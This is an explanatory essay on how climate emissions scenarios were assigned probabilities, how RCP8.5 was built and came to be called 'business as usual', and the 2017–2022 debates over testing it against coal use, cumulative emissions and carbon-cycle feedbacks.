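Assigning a probability to an entire path of world development may be too difficult. O'Neill (2003), in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections*, argued that experts can make better judgements once they assume a particular path. For example, they might have little idea how far globalisation will go, but could say more about economic growth in a world where trade barriers are falling. He therefore assigned no probabilities to the paths themselves and estimated the probability of different population outcomes within each.

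O'Neill started from 1,000 equally likely simulations of world population made at IIASA. SRES described fertility, mortality and migration in each storyline as high, medium or low, so he ranked the simulations on each of these measures, separately for industrialised and developing countries, and divided each ranking into high, medium and low thirds. The A2 storyline has high fertility and high mortality in both regions, with medium migration. Only 32 simulations met all these conditions, and he used their spread as the distribution for A2.

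In these simulations, the 95% interval for world population in 2100 was 7 to 15 billion. SRES used 15 billion for A2, which was at the top of this interval and about 4 billion above the median. This was mainly because demographers had changed their outlook for fertility and mortality since the projection that SRES used.

O'Neill calculated emissions by combining the 32 populations with emissions per person from four A2 scenarios. The resulting 95% interval for 2100 was 51 to 117 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the four scenarios ranged from 103 to 121 billion. So even a reader certain that the world would follow the A2 storyline would have had reason to expect lower emissions than SRES projected.

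This calculation assumes that emissions rise in proportion to population and that the four paths for emissions per person are equally likely. O'Neill said that neither assumption was well founded. The second assumption also brings back equal weighting, though only within a storyline.

O'Neill warned against using his counts to weight the storylines, because they are extremely sensitive to how closely the simulations link fertility in different regions. The population assumptions of A2 matched 32 simulations, those of B2 matched 14, and those shared by A1 and B1 matched 7. Since the simulations are equally likely, these counts would make A2's assumptions more than twice as likely as B2's. But A1 and B1 combine low fertility in developing countries with medium fertility in industrialised ones, which rarely happens in simulations where fertility tends to move together across regions.

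The other 947 simulations matched none of the storylines. O'Neill's definitions were strict, and looser ones would have matched more simulations. Still, a user who divides 100% of the probability among the four storylines ignores every future that fits none of them.

*Probabilistic scenario analysis*, a 2014 presentation by van Vuuren and Riahi, describes a 2008 study that extended the conditional method to other drivers of emissions. The researchers chose input ranges for an energy model to fit each storyline and sampled from them in 500 runs. The results for A1, A2 and B2 overlapped strongly. When storylines overlap like this, moving weight from one to another changes the odds of high emissions less than the separate lines on an SRES graph suggest. A user who wants one overall probability must still choose the weights.

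### Building emissions from their causes

The MIT group made its own distribution of emissions, so it did not need weights for the SRES scenarios. In *Uncertainty in emissions projections for climate models* (2002, first issued as a report in 2001), Webster, Babiker and colleagues selected 12 uncertain inputs to a model of the world economy. Most were emissions per unit of economic activity, for which they used published data. They used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining probability distributions from specialists, for the growth of labour productivity and the rate of improvement in energy efficiency.

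Five economists took part. Their combined distribution for China's initial economic growth had a median of 5.2% a year and a 95% range of 1.7 to 8.5%. For the United States, the median was 3.3% and the range 1.7 to 4.5%. The researchers then drew 10,000 random sets of inputs and used a simplified version of the economic model to calculate the emissions from each.

The economists gave probabilities for quantities they knew something about, and the model's equations linked those quantities to emissions, so none of the economists had to say how likely A1FI was. This partly answers the objection in the SRES about interdependent variables, if the equations are right.

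But five economists is a small sample, and they were not independent of the study. Two were among its authors, who thanked the other three as colleagues. The authors also weighted all five equally and assumed that fast growth in one region meant fast growth in every region. That assumption makes very high and very low global emissions more common, because slow growth in one region never offsets fast growth in another.

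In the MIT distribution, the 95% range for carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 with no climate policy was 26 to 139 billion tonnes a year, with a mean of 70 billion. The A1T scenario's 16 billion tonnes is below this range. Weighting the six illustrative scenarios equally gives A1T a probability of 17%, whereas the MIT distribution gives emissions that low a probability of less than 2.5%.

Webster and colleagues then fed the emissions into a climate model. They kept combinations of climate sensitivity, ocean heat uptake and particle cooling consistent with temperatures observed in the twentieth century. In 250 runs without climate policy, the median warming from 1990 to 2100 was 2.4°C, with a 95% interval of 1.0–4.9°C. With emissions limits that tightened through the century, the median fell to 1.6°C and the interval to 0.8–3.2°C.

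Wigley and Raper's interval also ends at 4.9°C, but it is a 90% interval, so it leaves a one in twenty chance of greater warming, compared with one in forty for the MIT interval. The difference in the medians, 3.1 and 2.4°C, is more important, and unequal weights on the SRES scenarios could not fully account for it. The MIT group was unsure whether poorer countries would be willing or able to clean up their air, so it allowed for the possibility that sulphur emissions, which cool the climate, keep rising. No weighting of the six illustrative scenarios can include that possibility, because sulphur emissions decline after about 2040 in all of them.

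The MIT results also show that a user who chooses one emissions path and considers only the uncertainty about the climate can miss most of the risk of warming above 4°C. The chance of such warming was 8.4% when both emissions and the climate's response could vary. It fell to 1.2% when emissions were fixed at their median path, and to 0.6% when the climate's response was fixed instead.

A distribution built this way can still be far too narrow, because it covers uncertainty about the inputs but much less of the uncertainty about the model. The same group later rebuilt the economic and climate parts of its model. *Uncertainty in Greenhouse Emissions and Costs of Atmospheric Stabilization* (Webster, Paltsev and colleagues, 2008) assigned distributions to 100 economic inputs instead of 12. *Probabilistic Forecast for Twenty-First-Century Climate* (Sokolov, Stone and colleagues, 2009) combined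 the new emissions with a revised climate model and found a median warming of 5.1°C by the last decade of the century. The group's study before these revisions had put the chance of warming above 4.9°C at one in forty.

Several changes together explain the increase. In two of the more important ones, the researchers accounted for the cooling effect of twentieth-century volcanic eruptions, which had hidden some of the warming from greenhouse gases, and adopted a new method for projecting economic growth, which eliminated many of the low-emissions cases. When they used other estimates of how much heat the ocean had absorbed, the median fell to 4.1°C.

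In MIT's 2009 results, the median projection without climate policy had a radiative forcing very similar to that of A1FI, so about half of the simulated futures had a forcing at least that high. Weighting the six illustrative scenarios equally had given A1FI, the most extreme of them, a probability of 1/6.

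## How RCP8.5 was built and came to be called business as usual

The four scenarios that followed SRES, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), also came without probabilities. Their designers chose the highest, RCP8.5, to lie near the top of the published range. Many scientists, officials and journalists still came to call it "business as usual", and some treated it as the future to expect if governments did nothing.

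### Forcing before society

The SRES process had run in sequence, from storylines to emissions, and climate modellers had to wait for the results. That was too slow for the IPCC's fifth assessment. The assessment was due in 2013, and modellers needed their inputs by 2010 (Hausfather, 2019, *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*).

Researchers therefore split the work. They picked four levels of radiative forcing for 2100 and gave climate modellers a pathway to each. Meanwhile, other teams would work out which populations, economies and policies could lead to those levels, and later combine their results with the climate simulations. The IPCC had decided to leave scenario development to the research community this time, though an IPCC expert meeting settled on the four levels in September 2007.

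The selectors reviewed 324 published scenarios, whose forcing in 2100 ranged from about 2.5 watts per square metre to between 8 and 9, and sometimes higher. Thirty-seven of them, from seven modelling teams, met the selection criteria. The four pathways are named after the forcing they reach, which is about 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 watts per square metre. The selectors wanted an even number of pathways so that none would be in the middle, as IS92a had been in the 1992 set, but users still settled on the highest one.

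The selectors also wanted the pathways to be about 2 watts apart, so that climate models would give clearly different results. Simulated climates have warm and cool decades by chance, and this noise can hide the effect of added greenhouse gases. Averaging several runs reduces the noise only in proportion to the square root of their number, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many runs to detect with the same confidence. A pathway with very strong forcing is useful because its effect can be detected in fewer runs, and each run of a complex climate model takes an enormous amount of computing time.

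Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, give continuity as another reason for including a high pathway in the new set, since it let researchers compare their results with decades of earlier work. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had a business-as-usual scenario with a forcing of 10 watts per square metre in 2100.

This approach saved time, but the pathways did not share a common account of society. Each came from a different team, with its own model and assumptions. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis produced RCP8.5, and teams in Japan, the United States and the Netherlands produced the others. The designers warned users not to interpret the differences between pathways as the effect of climate policy, and they attached no likelihood to any of the four. A full set of socio-economic scenarios was due in time for the assessment but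 appeared in 2017, about five years late. Until then, most people had only the RCPs.

### The world behind RCP8.5

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world based on an update of A2, the SRES storyline of self-reliant regions. Nakicenovic, who had led the SRES team, was a co-author. Population reaches 12 billion in 2100, compared with 15 billion in the original A2. Income per person is about 20,000 dollars (at 2005 prices), well below the median of published scenarios. Because there are so many people, world output is still around 250 trillion dollars, in the middle of the published range.

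In RCP8.5, energy efficiency improves slowly. The energy used per dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, compared with about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. Over a century, energy per dollar falls to 61% of its initial value at the slower rate and to 37% at the historical rate. With the same population and income, the historical rate would therefore leave energy demand in 2100 about 40% lower than in RCP8.5.

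In RCP8.5, energy demand almost triples over the century, and fossil fuels meet most of it. Coal use increases almost tenfold. Riahi and colleagues assumed that the cost of renewable energy would fall slowly, by less than 10% each time capacity doubled, and that easily extracted oil and gas would become scarce. Countries rely on their own fuels, and some make liquid fuel from coal. Annual greenhouse gas emissions triple, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

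RCP8.5 has no climate policy, but Riahi and colleagues assumed that governments would carry out their existing and planned air-quality laws. In the scenario, these laws cut global sulphur dioxide emissions by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030.

RCP8.5's forcing was at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then published, although about 40 published scenarios had a similar forcing. Most no-policy scenarios had carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 closer to those of RCP6.0. This percentile ranks RCP8.5 among published scenarios and doesn't measure how likely it was. Still, the modellers' work gave no reason to treat RCP8.5 as the typical future without climate policy.

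Detlef van Vuuren, one of the designers, told Hausfather that emissions this high require a particular combination of conditions, such as rapid population growth with heavy coal use. Many more combinations lead to a forcing of 6 or 7 watts per square metre, because a high value for one factor can offset a low value for another. If each of the four factors in the Kaya identity could be low, middle or high, with equal effects on emissions, 51 of the 81 combinations would be within one step of the middle and only 5 within one step of the top. These proportions are an illustration rather than an estimate, because the real factors are linked.

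The socio-economic scenarios of 2017 gave similar results. Without climate policy, their forcing ranged from 5 to 8.5 watts per square metre, and the intermediate storyline, SSP2, produced about 6.5. Of the five storylines, only SSP5 could reach 8.5. It did so through very rapid economic growth, with population peaking around 2050 and then falling to roughly its present level. RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 have nearly the same forcing but describe very different societies.

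### From "no policy" to "most likely"

All the SRES scenarios, including those with low emissions, excluded climate policy. Of the four RCPs, only RCP8.5, which had the highest forcing, came from a model run without climate policy. A reader comparing the four could easily conclude that emissions would be high without climate policy and lower with it.

That conclusion depended on which scenarios the designers had chosen. RCP4.5 has a forcing similar to that of B1, an SRES scenario without climate policy, and the designers said RCP6.0 could represent either a medium baseline or a weak climate policy. Richard Moss and colleagues, who set out the plan for the new scenarios in 2010, had also warned users not to treat RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the other three pathways. Its assumptions about society and technology differed from theirs, so the gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 reflected more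 than policy.

Many users drew the contrast anyway. The Climate Impacts Research Consortium (CIRC), a climate service in the north-western United States, mostly used two of the pathways. CIRC's *Human Choice, Warming, & Emissions* presents the uncertainty about emissions as a choice between cutting them, through measures such as the Paris Agreement, and staying on a high path "by keeping things business as usual".

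In the scenario's founding paper, Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a relatively conservative business as usual case" and, in their conclusions, a "high-emission business as usual scenario". Riahi later told Hausfather that he had meant the higher end of the possible baselines, and wished he had been clearer. His wording allowed for other business-as-usual scenarios with lower emissions, but the RCP set contained no other no-policy run, so RCP8.5 easily became "the" business-as-usual scenario. That is how it appeared in the press. Eos' *The Debate over the United Nations Energy Emissions Projections*, for example, describes RCP8.5 as "sometimes called the business-as-usual scenario".

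It is less clear how far the IPCC adopted the label. Pielke and Ritchie say that the panel labelled RCP8.5 "the single business-as-usual scenario of the set". But the IPCC wrote in its fifth assessment that the idea of business as usual over a century was "hard to fathom", and its 2014 synthesis report placed scenarios without additional climate policy between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt recalled that the IPCC had suggested dropping the term in the fifth assessment.

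Chris Field, who had co-chaired the assessment's working group on the effects of climate change, later defended the business-as-usual label in an article with Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They wrote that people had long described RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway, with continued emphasis on fossil fuels and no climate policies, and added, "This remains 100% accurate." Heins reproduces the passage in *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science*.

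Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Field and McNutt used "business as usual" for a future without climate policy. Pielke and Ritchie define it as the most likely future if nobody acts to change course, and they trace this meaning partly to cost-benefit analysis. In 1981 the Reagan administration ordered US agencies to compare the costs and benefits of proposed regulations. To do this, an analyst compares a future with the regulation to a future without it, and usually treats the future without it as a prediction.

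Field and McNutt's definition of business as usual covers every no-policy scenario, including B1, so it doesn't single out RCP8.5. In Pielke and Ritchie's sense, calling RCP8.5 business as usual implies a judgment about its likelihood that its designers had declined to make. Van Vuuren told Hausfather that RCP8.5 was "never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario".

The label could influence a whole analysis. Tom Steyer, Michael Bloomberg and Henry Paulson funded Risky Business, a project to estimate what climate change would cost the US economy. Rotter, relaying Pielke's criticism in *Climate Cooking*, writes that the project's report called RCP8.5 "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory" and built its economic analysis around it.

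The climate modeller Marco Giorgetta instead stated, in German slides about the new simulations (Giorgetta, in *CMIP5*), that all four RCPs were equally likely, which would give RCP8.5 a probability of 25%. Because the designers declined to state likelihoods, some readers treated RCP8.5 as the expected pathway and others as one of four equally likely ones.

The researchers who did estimate the odds disagreed widely. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding its emissions at 35%. The two estimates are of somewhat different things, but even by the higher one, emissions will probably not exceed those of RCP8.5.

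The IPCC explicitly rejected the label in 2022, in a sixth-assessment chapter with Riahi as a lead author. University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5* quotes the chapter's conclusion that high-end scenarios can be "very useful to explore high-end risks" but should not be presented as business as usual.

### How common the label was

Pielke and Ritchie describe RCP8.5 as the most commonly used of the four pathways. Hausfather wrote that "hundreds" of papers published after the fifth assessment called RCP8.5 business as usual. His figure is evidence that the label was widespread, but he gave no search method, so we can't use it to estimate what share of RCP8.5 studies used the label.

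The share of papers that call RCP8.5 "business as usual" would be hard to measure reliably. A search for papers containing both terms would also find papers that criticise the label and papers that use the phrase for something else, such as a company's plans. Someone would have to read at least a sample to check how each paper uses the phrase. They would also need to separate studies that ran only RCP8.5 from those that ran several pathways, because the label misleads readers more when they have no other pathway to compare it with.

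### Where an extreme pathway is useful

Many studies can reasonably use RCP8.5 because their conclusions do not depend on how likely it is. Its strong signal helps researchers measure how rainfall responds to warming, for example, or separate the human contribution to a change in climate from natural variability. They can also scale down the geographical pattern of change from a strongly forced simulation to estimate the effects of less warming, although this works less well for changes that are not proportional to temperature.

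Stress testing is another sound use. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a climate service at the University of Victoria in Canada, pointed out in a 2021 brief that emergency planners are concerned with unlikely but very harmful disasters. A planner can ask whether a dam would survive an extreme climate without expecting that climate, but needs to know that the case is extreme. Otherwise, the city may spend money on the dam that would save more lives elsewhere.

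The choice of pathway matters less for shorter projects because, according to the consortium, global climate does not differ significantly between the scenarios until near the middle of the century. An engineer designing something to last twenty years will get similar results from RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. The brief reports a dispute over whether RCP8.5 tracked actual emissions closely enough to be the best choice for planning to 2050.

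Some defenders of RCP8.5 argue that its level of warming could occur even if its emissions do not. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 is fine actually* points out that people often confuse emissions, the concentrations they produce and the resulting forcing, and that the links between them are uncertain. For instance, warming could release methane from frozen soils, which would add to the forcing. Most experiments with the RCPs could not show such effects because modellers fixed the greenhouse gas concentrations in advance.

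Researchers have tested part of this argument by giving climate models the emissions behind RCP8.5 instead of fixed concentrations. On average, the concentration of carbon dioxide ended 44 parts per million higher and the forcing about 0.25 watts per square metre higher. The extra forcing is only about a tenth of the 2.5-watt gap between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, though models that represent thawing permafrost better might produce a larger increase. The possibility of strong feedbacks is a good reason to study high forcing, but it does not make a tenfold increase in coal use any more likely.

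A study goes wrong when it uses RCP8.5 as its only future, or attributes the whole difference between RCP8.5 and another pathway to climate policy. A study of the effects on people can also go wrong by using RCP8.5's forcing without the society that RCP8.5 assumes. The 12 billion mostly poor people in RCP8.5 would be much more vulnerable to floods or crop failures than the smaller, far richer population of SSP5-8.5, although the physical climate would be similar.

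### How the baseline changes the size of the task

Schmidt thought that if the criticism only led scientists to stop saying "business as usual", the change would be fine but "not very substantive". That is true of a study of physical processes, which might need only a sentence or two edited, but when the label determines the baseline of a calculation, removing it can change the result.

In RCP8.5, the world emits about 7,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. Using the same model and storyline, Riahi and colleagues found that the world would have to avoid about 40% of these emissions to limit forcing to 6 watts per square metre, 60% to limit it to 4.5, and 87% to limit it to 2.6. Because they held the storyline constant, their results show the difference climate policy would make, which a comparison between RCP8.5 and the official RCP4.5 does not.

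If the world would reach only 6 watts per square metre without climate policy, its emissions would be about 4,400 billion tonnes. Some of the emissions cuts that policy would have to make from an RCP8.5 baseline would then happen without policy.

| Forcing target (watts per square metre) | Emissions allowed (billion tonnes of CO2) | To avoid, from RCP8.5 | To avoid, from a 6-watt baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
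| 4.5 | 2,900 | 4,400 (60%) | 1,500 (33%) |
| 2.6 | 950 | 6,350 (87%) | 3,400 (78%) |

Policy has to prevent three times as much carbon dioxide to meet the 4.5-watt target if the baseline is RCP8.5 rather than a 6-watt scenario. For the stricter target, the percentage cuts are similar, but the RCP8.5 baseline requires almost twice as large a cut in tonnes. These figures are approximate, because a real 6-watt world without climate policy would emit a different mix of gases.

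The baseline can even affect whether a target appears possible. Earlier studies had suggested that a target of 2.6 watts per square metre might not be technically feasible starting from the scenario on which RCP8.5 was based. Riahi and colleagues found it feasible, but only after they let energy efficiency improve about twice as fast as in the baseline, at roughly the historical average of 1% a year. They noted that the measures and costs would have been different if they had started from B1, where efficiency was already improving quickly.

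A high baseline also makes climate policy look more beneficial. A chart in the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium brief shows warming by 2100 of about 5°C for SSP5-8.5, 4°C for an average no-policy scenario and 2.5°C for modest mitigation. Modest mitigation prevents 2.5°C of warming compared with the highest scenario, but 1.5°C compared with the average one. An analyst who uses too high a baseline will overestimate both the effort a target requires and the harm it prevents. These errors may not cancel out, so a policy could look like better or worse value than it is.

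## How RCP8.5 was tested against emissions and coal use

A scenario without a probability cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can, because its authors never claimed it would happen. Researchers can still compare its early years with actual emissions, examine its assumptions about fuel, income and population, and compare its later years with independent energy outlooks. Several groups ran checks like these on RCP8.5 between 2017 and 2022, and they disagreed about the results.

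The disagreement was partly about what RCP8.5 was for. It assumes no climate policy, and governments have since adopted some, so emissions could fall below it without showing that it was wrong about a world without policy. But the same shortfall would be direct evidence against using RCP8.5 as the expected future, and the critics were mainly testing that use.

### The return to coal

RCP8.5 depends heavily on coal. In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (2017), Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi examined the energy models behind the scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment. Many of these models use coal as a backstop, the fuel that meets whatever demand remains once oil and gas become expensive. They assume better mining technology will keep making more of the coal underground worth extracting. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that past coal assessments did not support this assumption,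 and concluded that futures with a vast expansion of coal were "exceptionally unlikely".

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, brought the criticism to a much wider audience. Glen Peters works at CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo. The two asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, they contrasted a fivefold increase in coal by 2100 with actual coal use, which seemed to have peaked. (The almost tenfold increase that Riahi and colleagues described starts from 2000, before most of China's coal boom.)

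The world used about 160 exajoules of coal energy a year in the late 2010s (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules). If that rose in a straight line to 800 exajoules over eighty years, the total would be about 38,000 exajoules. Proven reserves, which companies can profitably mine with existing technology, were about 1,070 billion tonnes, or roughly 25,000 exajoules. The world would therefore have to mine a great deal of coal that did not yet count as a reserve. This is physically possible, because far more coal lies underground and higher prices would make some of it profitable. But higher coal prices would also make wind and solar power more attractive, and RCP8.5 assumes that those stay fairly expensive.

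The claim that coal use had peaked was wrong. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, later reported record coal use in 2022, 2023 and 2024. But consumption in 2024 was only about a tenth higher than at the earlier peak in 2013. A fivefold increase over eighty years needs average growth of 2% a year, about twice the rate between 2013 and 2024. The criticism therefore still holds, though by a smaller margin than it seemed to in 2020.

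Hausfather and Peters used IEA outlooks for the years to 2040, which were based on countries' existing policies and targets. They estimated that current policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 5°C in the highest scenario. They called SSP5-8.5 "highly unlikely" and SSP3-7.0, an average scenario without climate policy, "unlikely". They considered a range of outcomes around modest or weak mitigation likely under current policies.

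Their reason was the one Schneider had given in 2001, that users will supply likelihoods themselves if the experts do not. Other researchers replied in *Nature* with a familiar objection, that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty.

### Income, population and energy outlooks

In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (2020), Matthew Burgess and colleagues examined why emissions were lower than the scenarios projected. They compared the four factors of the Kaya identity in the baseline scenarios with observations for 2005 to 2017 and IEA projections to 2040. Up to 2017, emissions were lower mainly because income per person had grown more slowly than the scenarios assumed. In the projections to 2040, carbon per unit of energy was also below the baselines, because the IEA expected less growth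 in coal use.

A shortfall in income is hard to make up. If a scenario has income per person growing by 2.5% a year for 45 years, but actual growth is only 2% a year for the first 15, income must then grow by about 2.75% a year for the remaining 30 to reach the scenario's level. Burgess and colleagues thought income was unlikely to catch up before mid-century, given ageing populations, debt and possible further economic crises.

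This finding about income counts less against RCP8.5 than against the baselines as a group, because RCP8.5 already assumed low income per person. RCP8.5 depends more on its population of 12 billion in 2100, which also looks high. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. SSP5-8.5 has a smaller population but depends on very fast economic growth, so the evidence on income is a greater problem for it.

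Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie then tested whole scenarios in *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C of warming by 2100* (2022). They took the scenarios collected for the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments and calculated how fast emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew in each. They kept those whose growth rates best matched observations from 2005 to 2020 and IEA projections to 2050. The scenarios they kept projected 2 to 3°C of warming by 2100, with a median of 2.2°C.

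The method is transparent, but its result depends on the IEA being roughly right. A future in which governments abandon their climate policies in the 2030s would fail the test, because the IEA did not project it. The median of 2.2°C is also only the middle of a collection of scenarios. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, a 2024 study, explains that ranks in such a collection are not probabilities, because the modellers never designed the scenarios to be equally likely. Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie noted that their subset did not represent every possible future.

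### The match with cumulative emissions

In August 2020, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy, then at the Woods Hole Research Center in Massachusetts, defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They argued that scenarios are planning tools and that nobody could validate one against emissions that had not yet happened. They also thought that a scenario should be useful in helping to bracket the possible outcomes but did not have to be the most realistic one.

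They nevertheless offered evidence that RCP8.5 was realistic. They added up all carbon dioxide emissions since 2005, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, because warming depends on the total amount in the air. By 2020, RCP8.5 was within 1% of the historical total and closer to it than any other RCP. For later years, they combined the IEA's outlooks with their own estimates of other emissions, and found that RCP8.5 was the best match through mid-century. *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) reports their conclusion that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it".

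Cumulative emissions can still match a scenario after annual fossil fuel emissions have diverged from it. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the scenario's fossil emissions grow by 1 billion tonnes every year. Actual fossil emissions do the same for eight years and then stop growing, while actual land-use emissions are higher than in the scenario.

| Billion tonnes of CO2 | Scenario | Actual |
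|---|---|---|
| Fossil emissions in year 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Fossil emissions in year 8 | 37 | 37 |
| Fossil emissions in year 15 | 44 | 37 |
| Total fossil emissions, years 1–15 | 555 | 527 |
| Total land-use emissions, years 1–15 | 45 | 75 |
| Total of both | 600 | 602 |

The totals differ by 0.3%, although the scenario's fossil emissions in the final year are 19% too high. The totals include eight years when the two agreed, so the recent gap has less effect on them, and the extra emissions from land use offset what remains. If both trends continue for another thirty years, emissions over that time will total about 1,875 billion tonnes in the scenario and 1,260 billion in the actual world.

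The pandemic also shows how slowly a running total of emissions responds. Schwalm and his co-authors calculated that restrictions lasting until the end of 2020 would cut emissions by 4.7 billion tonnes, less than 1% of the total since 2005, and took this as a sign that their result was robust. But 4.7 billion tonnes is more than a tenth of a year's emissions. If a fall that large barely changes the total, the end of growth in coal would also be slow to show up in it.

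The match for later years was less close. Compared with the IEA's outlook for current policies, RCP8.5 overestimated cumulative emissions to 2030 by 76.7 billion tonnes, while RCP4.5 underestimated them by 88.1 billion. RCP8.5 was therefore closer by 11 billion tonnes, or between three and four months of emissions. By 2050, RCP8.5 was 234.5 billion tonnes too high and RCP4.5 was 385.5 billion too low. TABLE, a platform for research on food systems, pointed out in its summary that RCP4.5 had the next highest emissions, so none of the four pathways fell between the two.

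Hausfather and Peters argued in a reply in the same journal that the match depended on land-use emissions, which are very uncertain. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, Schwalm and his co-authors had assumed that these emissions would increase, whereas they decline in the RCPs and SSPs. In Hausfather and Peters' own comparison, emissions under current and stated policies were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5 in both 2030 and 2050. They also applied the cumulative method to the newer scenarios and found that SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0 matched near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5, so RCP8.5 had been the closest match partly because it was compared with so few other scenarios.

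In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) still defended total carbon dioxide as the right measure, because carbon from coal and carbon from forests have the same effect in the atmosphere. They noted that RCP8.5 was also closest to the observed concentration, and that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected. But they claimed a better match only among the older RCPs, so they didn't answer the point about the newer scenarios.

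Schwalm and his co-authors were right that all the carbon matters for the climate, but a forecast has to treat the sources separately, because forest clearance and coal burning have different causes and may follow different trends. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air was also weak evidence, since much of that gas predates the RCPs and the pathways had had little time to diverge. In 2021 the Global Carbon Project, whose data Schwalm's paper had used, revised its estimates of recent land-use emissions downwards and found that total carbon dioxide emissions had been roughly flat for a decade.

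Some readers extended the match far beyond the period the data covered. ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming*, a summary by a network that campaigns on the world's ice and snow, starts with the match to within 1% in 2020, cites missing feedbacks, and concludes with warming of 3.3 to 5.4°C by 2100. Fifteen years of cumulative emissions cannot support a warming range for the end of the century, because emissions paths that agree in 2020 can diverge widely afterwards.

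### Whether feedbacks could make up the difference

The climatologist Michael Mann objected to the *Nature* commentary on the day it appeared. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), he called it an opinion piece rather than a peer-reviewed article. He preferred a 2016 study by Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, which estimated 3.2°C of warming under current policies and up to a 17% chance of more than 4.1°C.

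He was right about the kind of article Hausfather and Peters had written, but the 2016 study's central estimate was only 0.2°C higher than theirs. The study's estimated chance of warming above 4.1°C included uncertainty about the climate as well as emissions, so it did not show that RCP8.5's coal use was likely.

Mann's main scientific objection was that projections based on fixed concentrations, including those in the commentary, leave out carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming causes land and sea to absorb less carbon dioxide or to release some. His example was that season's Australian bushfires, which had released roughly twice as much carbon as a year of the country's fossil fuel use. Schwalm and his co-authors made a similar argument for preferring RCP8.5 to RCP4.5 for 2050, since the IEA's outlooks do not include carbon from thawing permafrost or more frequent fires.

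The fixed concentrations include a single best estimate of feedbacks but not the uncertainty around it, as Carbon Brief's *How 'carbon-cycle feedbacks' could make global warming worse* (2020) explains. Carbon Brief examined that uncertainty using 39 estimates of feedback strength. Twelve came from different climate models, and the other 27 came from versions of one British model. Researchers had varied that model's settings and kept only the versions that reproduced past concentrations.

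The question was whether RCP6.0's emissions could produce RCP8.5's concentration of carbon dioxide. In the standard pathways, the concentration in 2100 is 670 parts per million for RCP6.0 and 936 for RCP8.5. With RCP6.0's emissions, the twelve models averaged 697 and the 27 versions averaged 722. Only one of the 39 estimates reached 936, and it came from a model version more sensitive to carbon dioxide than any climate model used in the fifth assessment.

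One in 39 can't be read as a probability, especially as 27 of the estimates come from the same model. Many of the models also lacked processes such as permafrost thaw, which adds carbon, and the nitrogen cycle, which tends to weaken the feedback. Still, in Carbon Brief's results, feedbacks widen the range of warming much more than they raise the average. With RCP6.0's emissions, average warming rose from 3°C to at most 3.2°C, while the top of the range rose from 3.9°C to 5°C.

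The argument is somewhat better for 2050, where the gap is smaller. About half of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air, and one part per million weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes. RCP8.5's excess of 234.5 billion tonnes over the IEA outlook would therefore add about 15 parts per million. ScienceBrief (2021), a review of more than 130 articles, puts the feedback at about 10 to 70 parts per million for each degree of warming. If the world warms by a further 0.7°C by 2050, the feedback would add 7 to 49 parts per million. But if RCP8.5's concentrations already include the middle of that range, 28 parts per million, the feedback would have to add 43 to close the gap. That is about 61 parts per million per degree, which is possible but near the top of the review's range.

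Mann also expected greater warming because the newest climate models were more sensitive than the previous generation. In 2021, the IPCC checked these models against observations and other evidence. For SSP2-4.5, which is close to many current-policy estimates, it projected 2.7°C of warming by the last two decades of the century, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. Warming above 4°C remained possible with such emissions, but less likely than Mann's reading of the new models suggested.

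Schmidt questioned the commentary's importance. He proposed ranking a criticism by the edits it would require, from changing a sentence or two, to reframing sections, to making major revisions to many papers, to rewriting every paper from scratch. The ranking would differ by field, because estimates of policy costs depend on the baseline much more than studies of physical processes do. Nobody had counted how many papers would need each kind of edit.

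### Estimates of the odds

Schwalm and his co-authors also cited a study of uncertainty about long-run economic growth, co-authored by Nordhaus, which estimated a 35% chance that emissions would exceed those of RCP8.5 by 2100. Later estimates were much lower. The ten-million-member study combined a large set of probabilistic emissions paths with a simple climate model, and put the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's emissions in 2100 well below 1%. Including the effect of uncertain feedbacks, it estimated about a 0.5% chance that forcing would exceed 8.5 watts per square metre by then.

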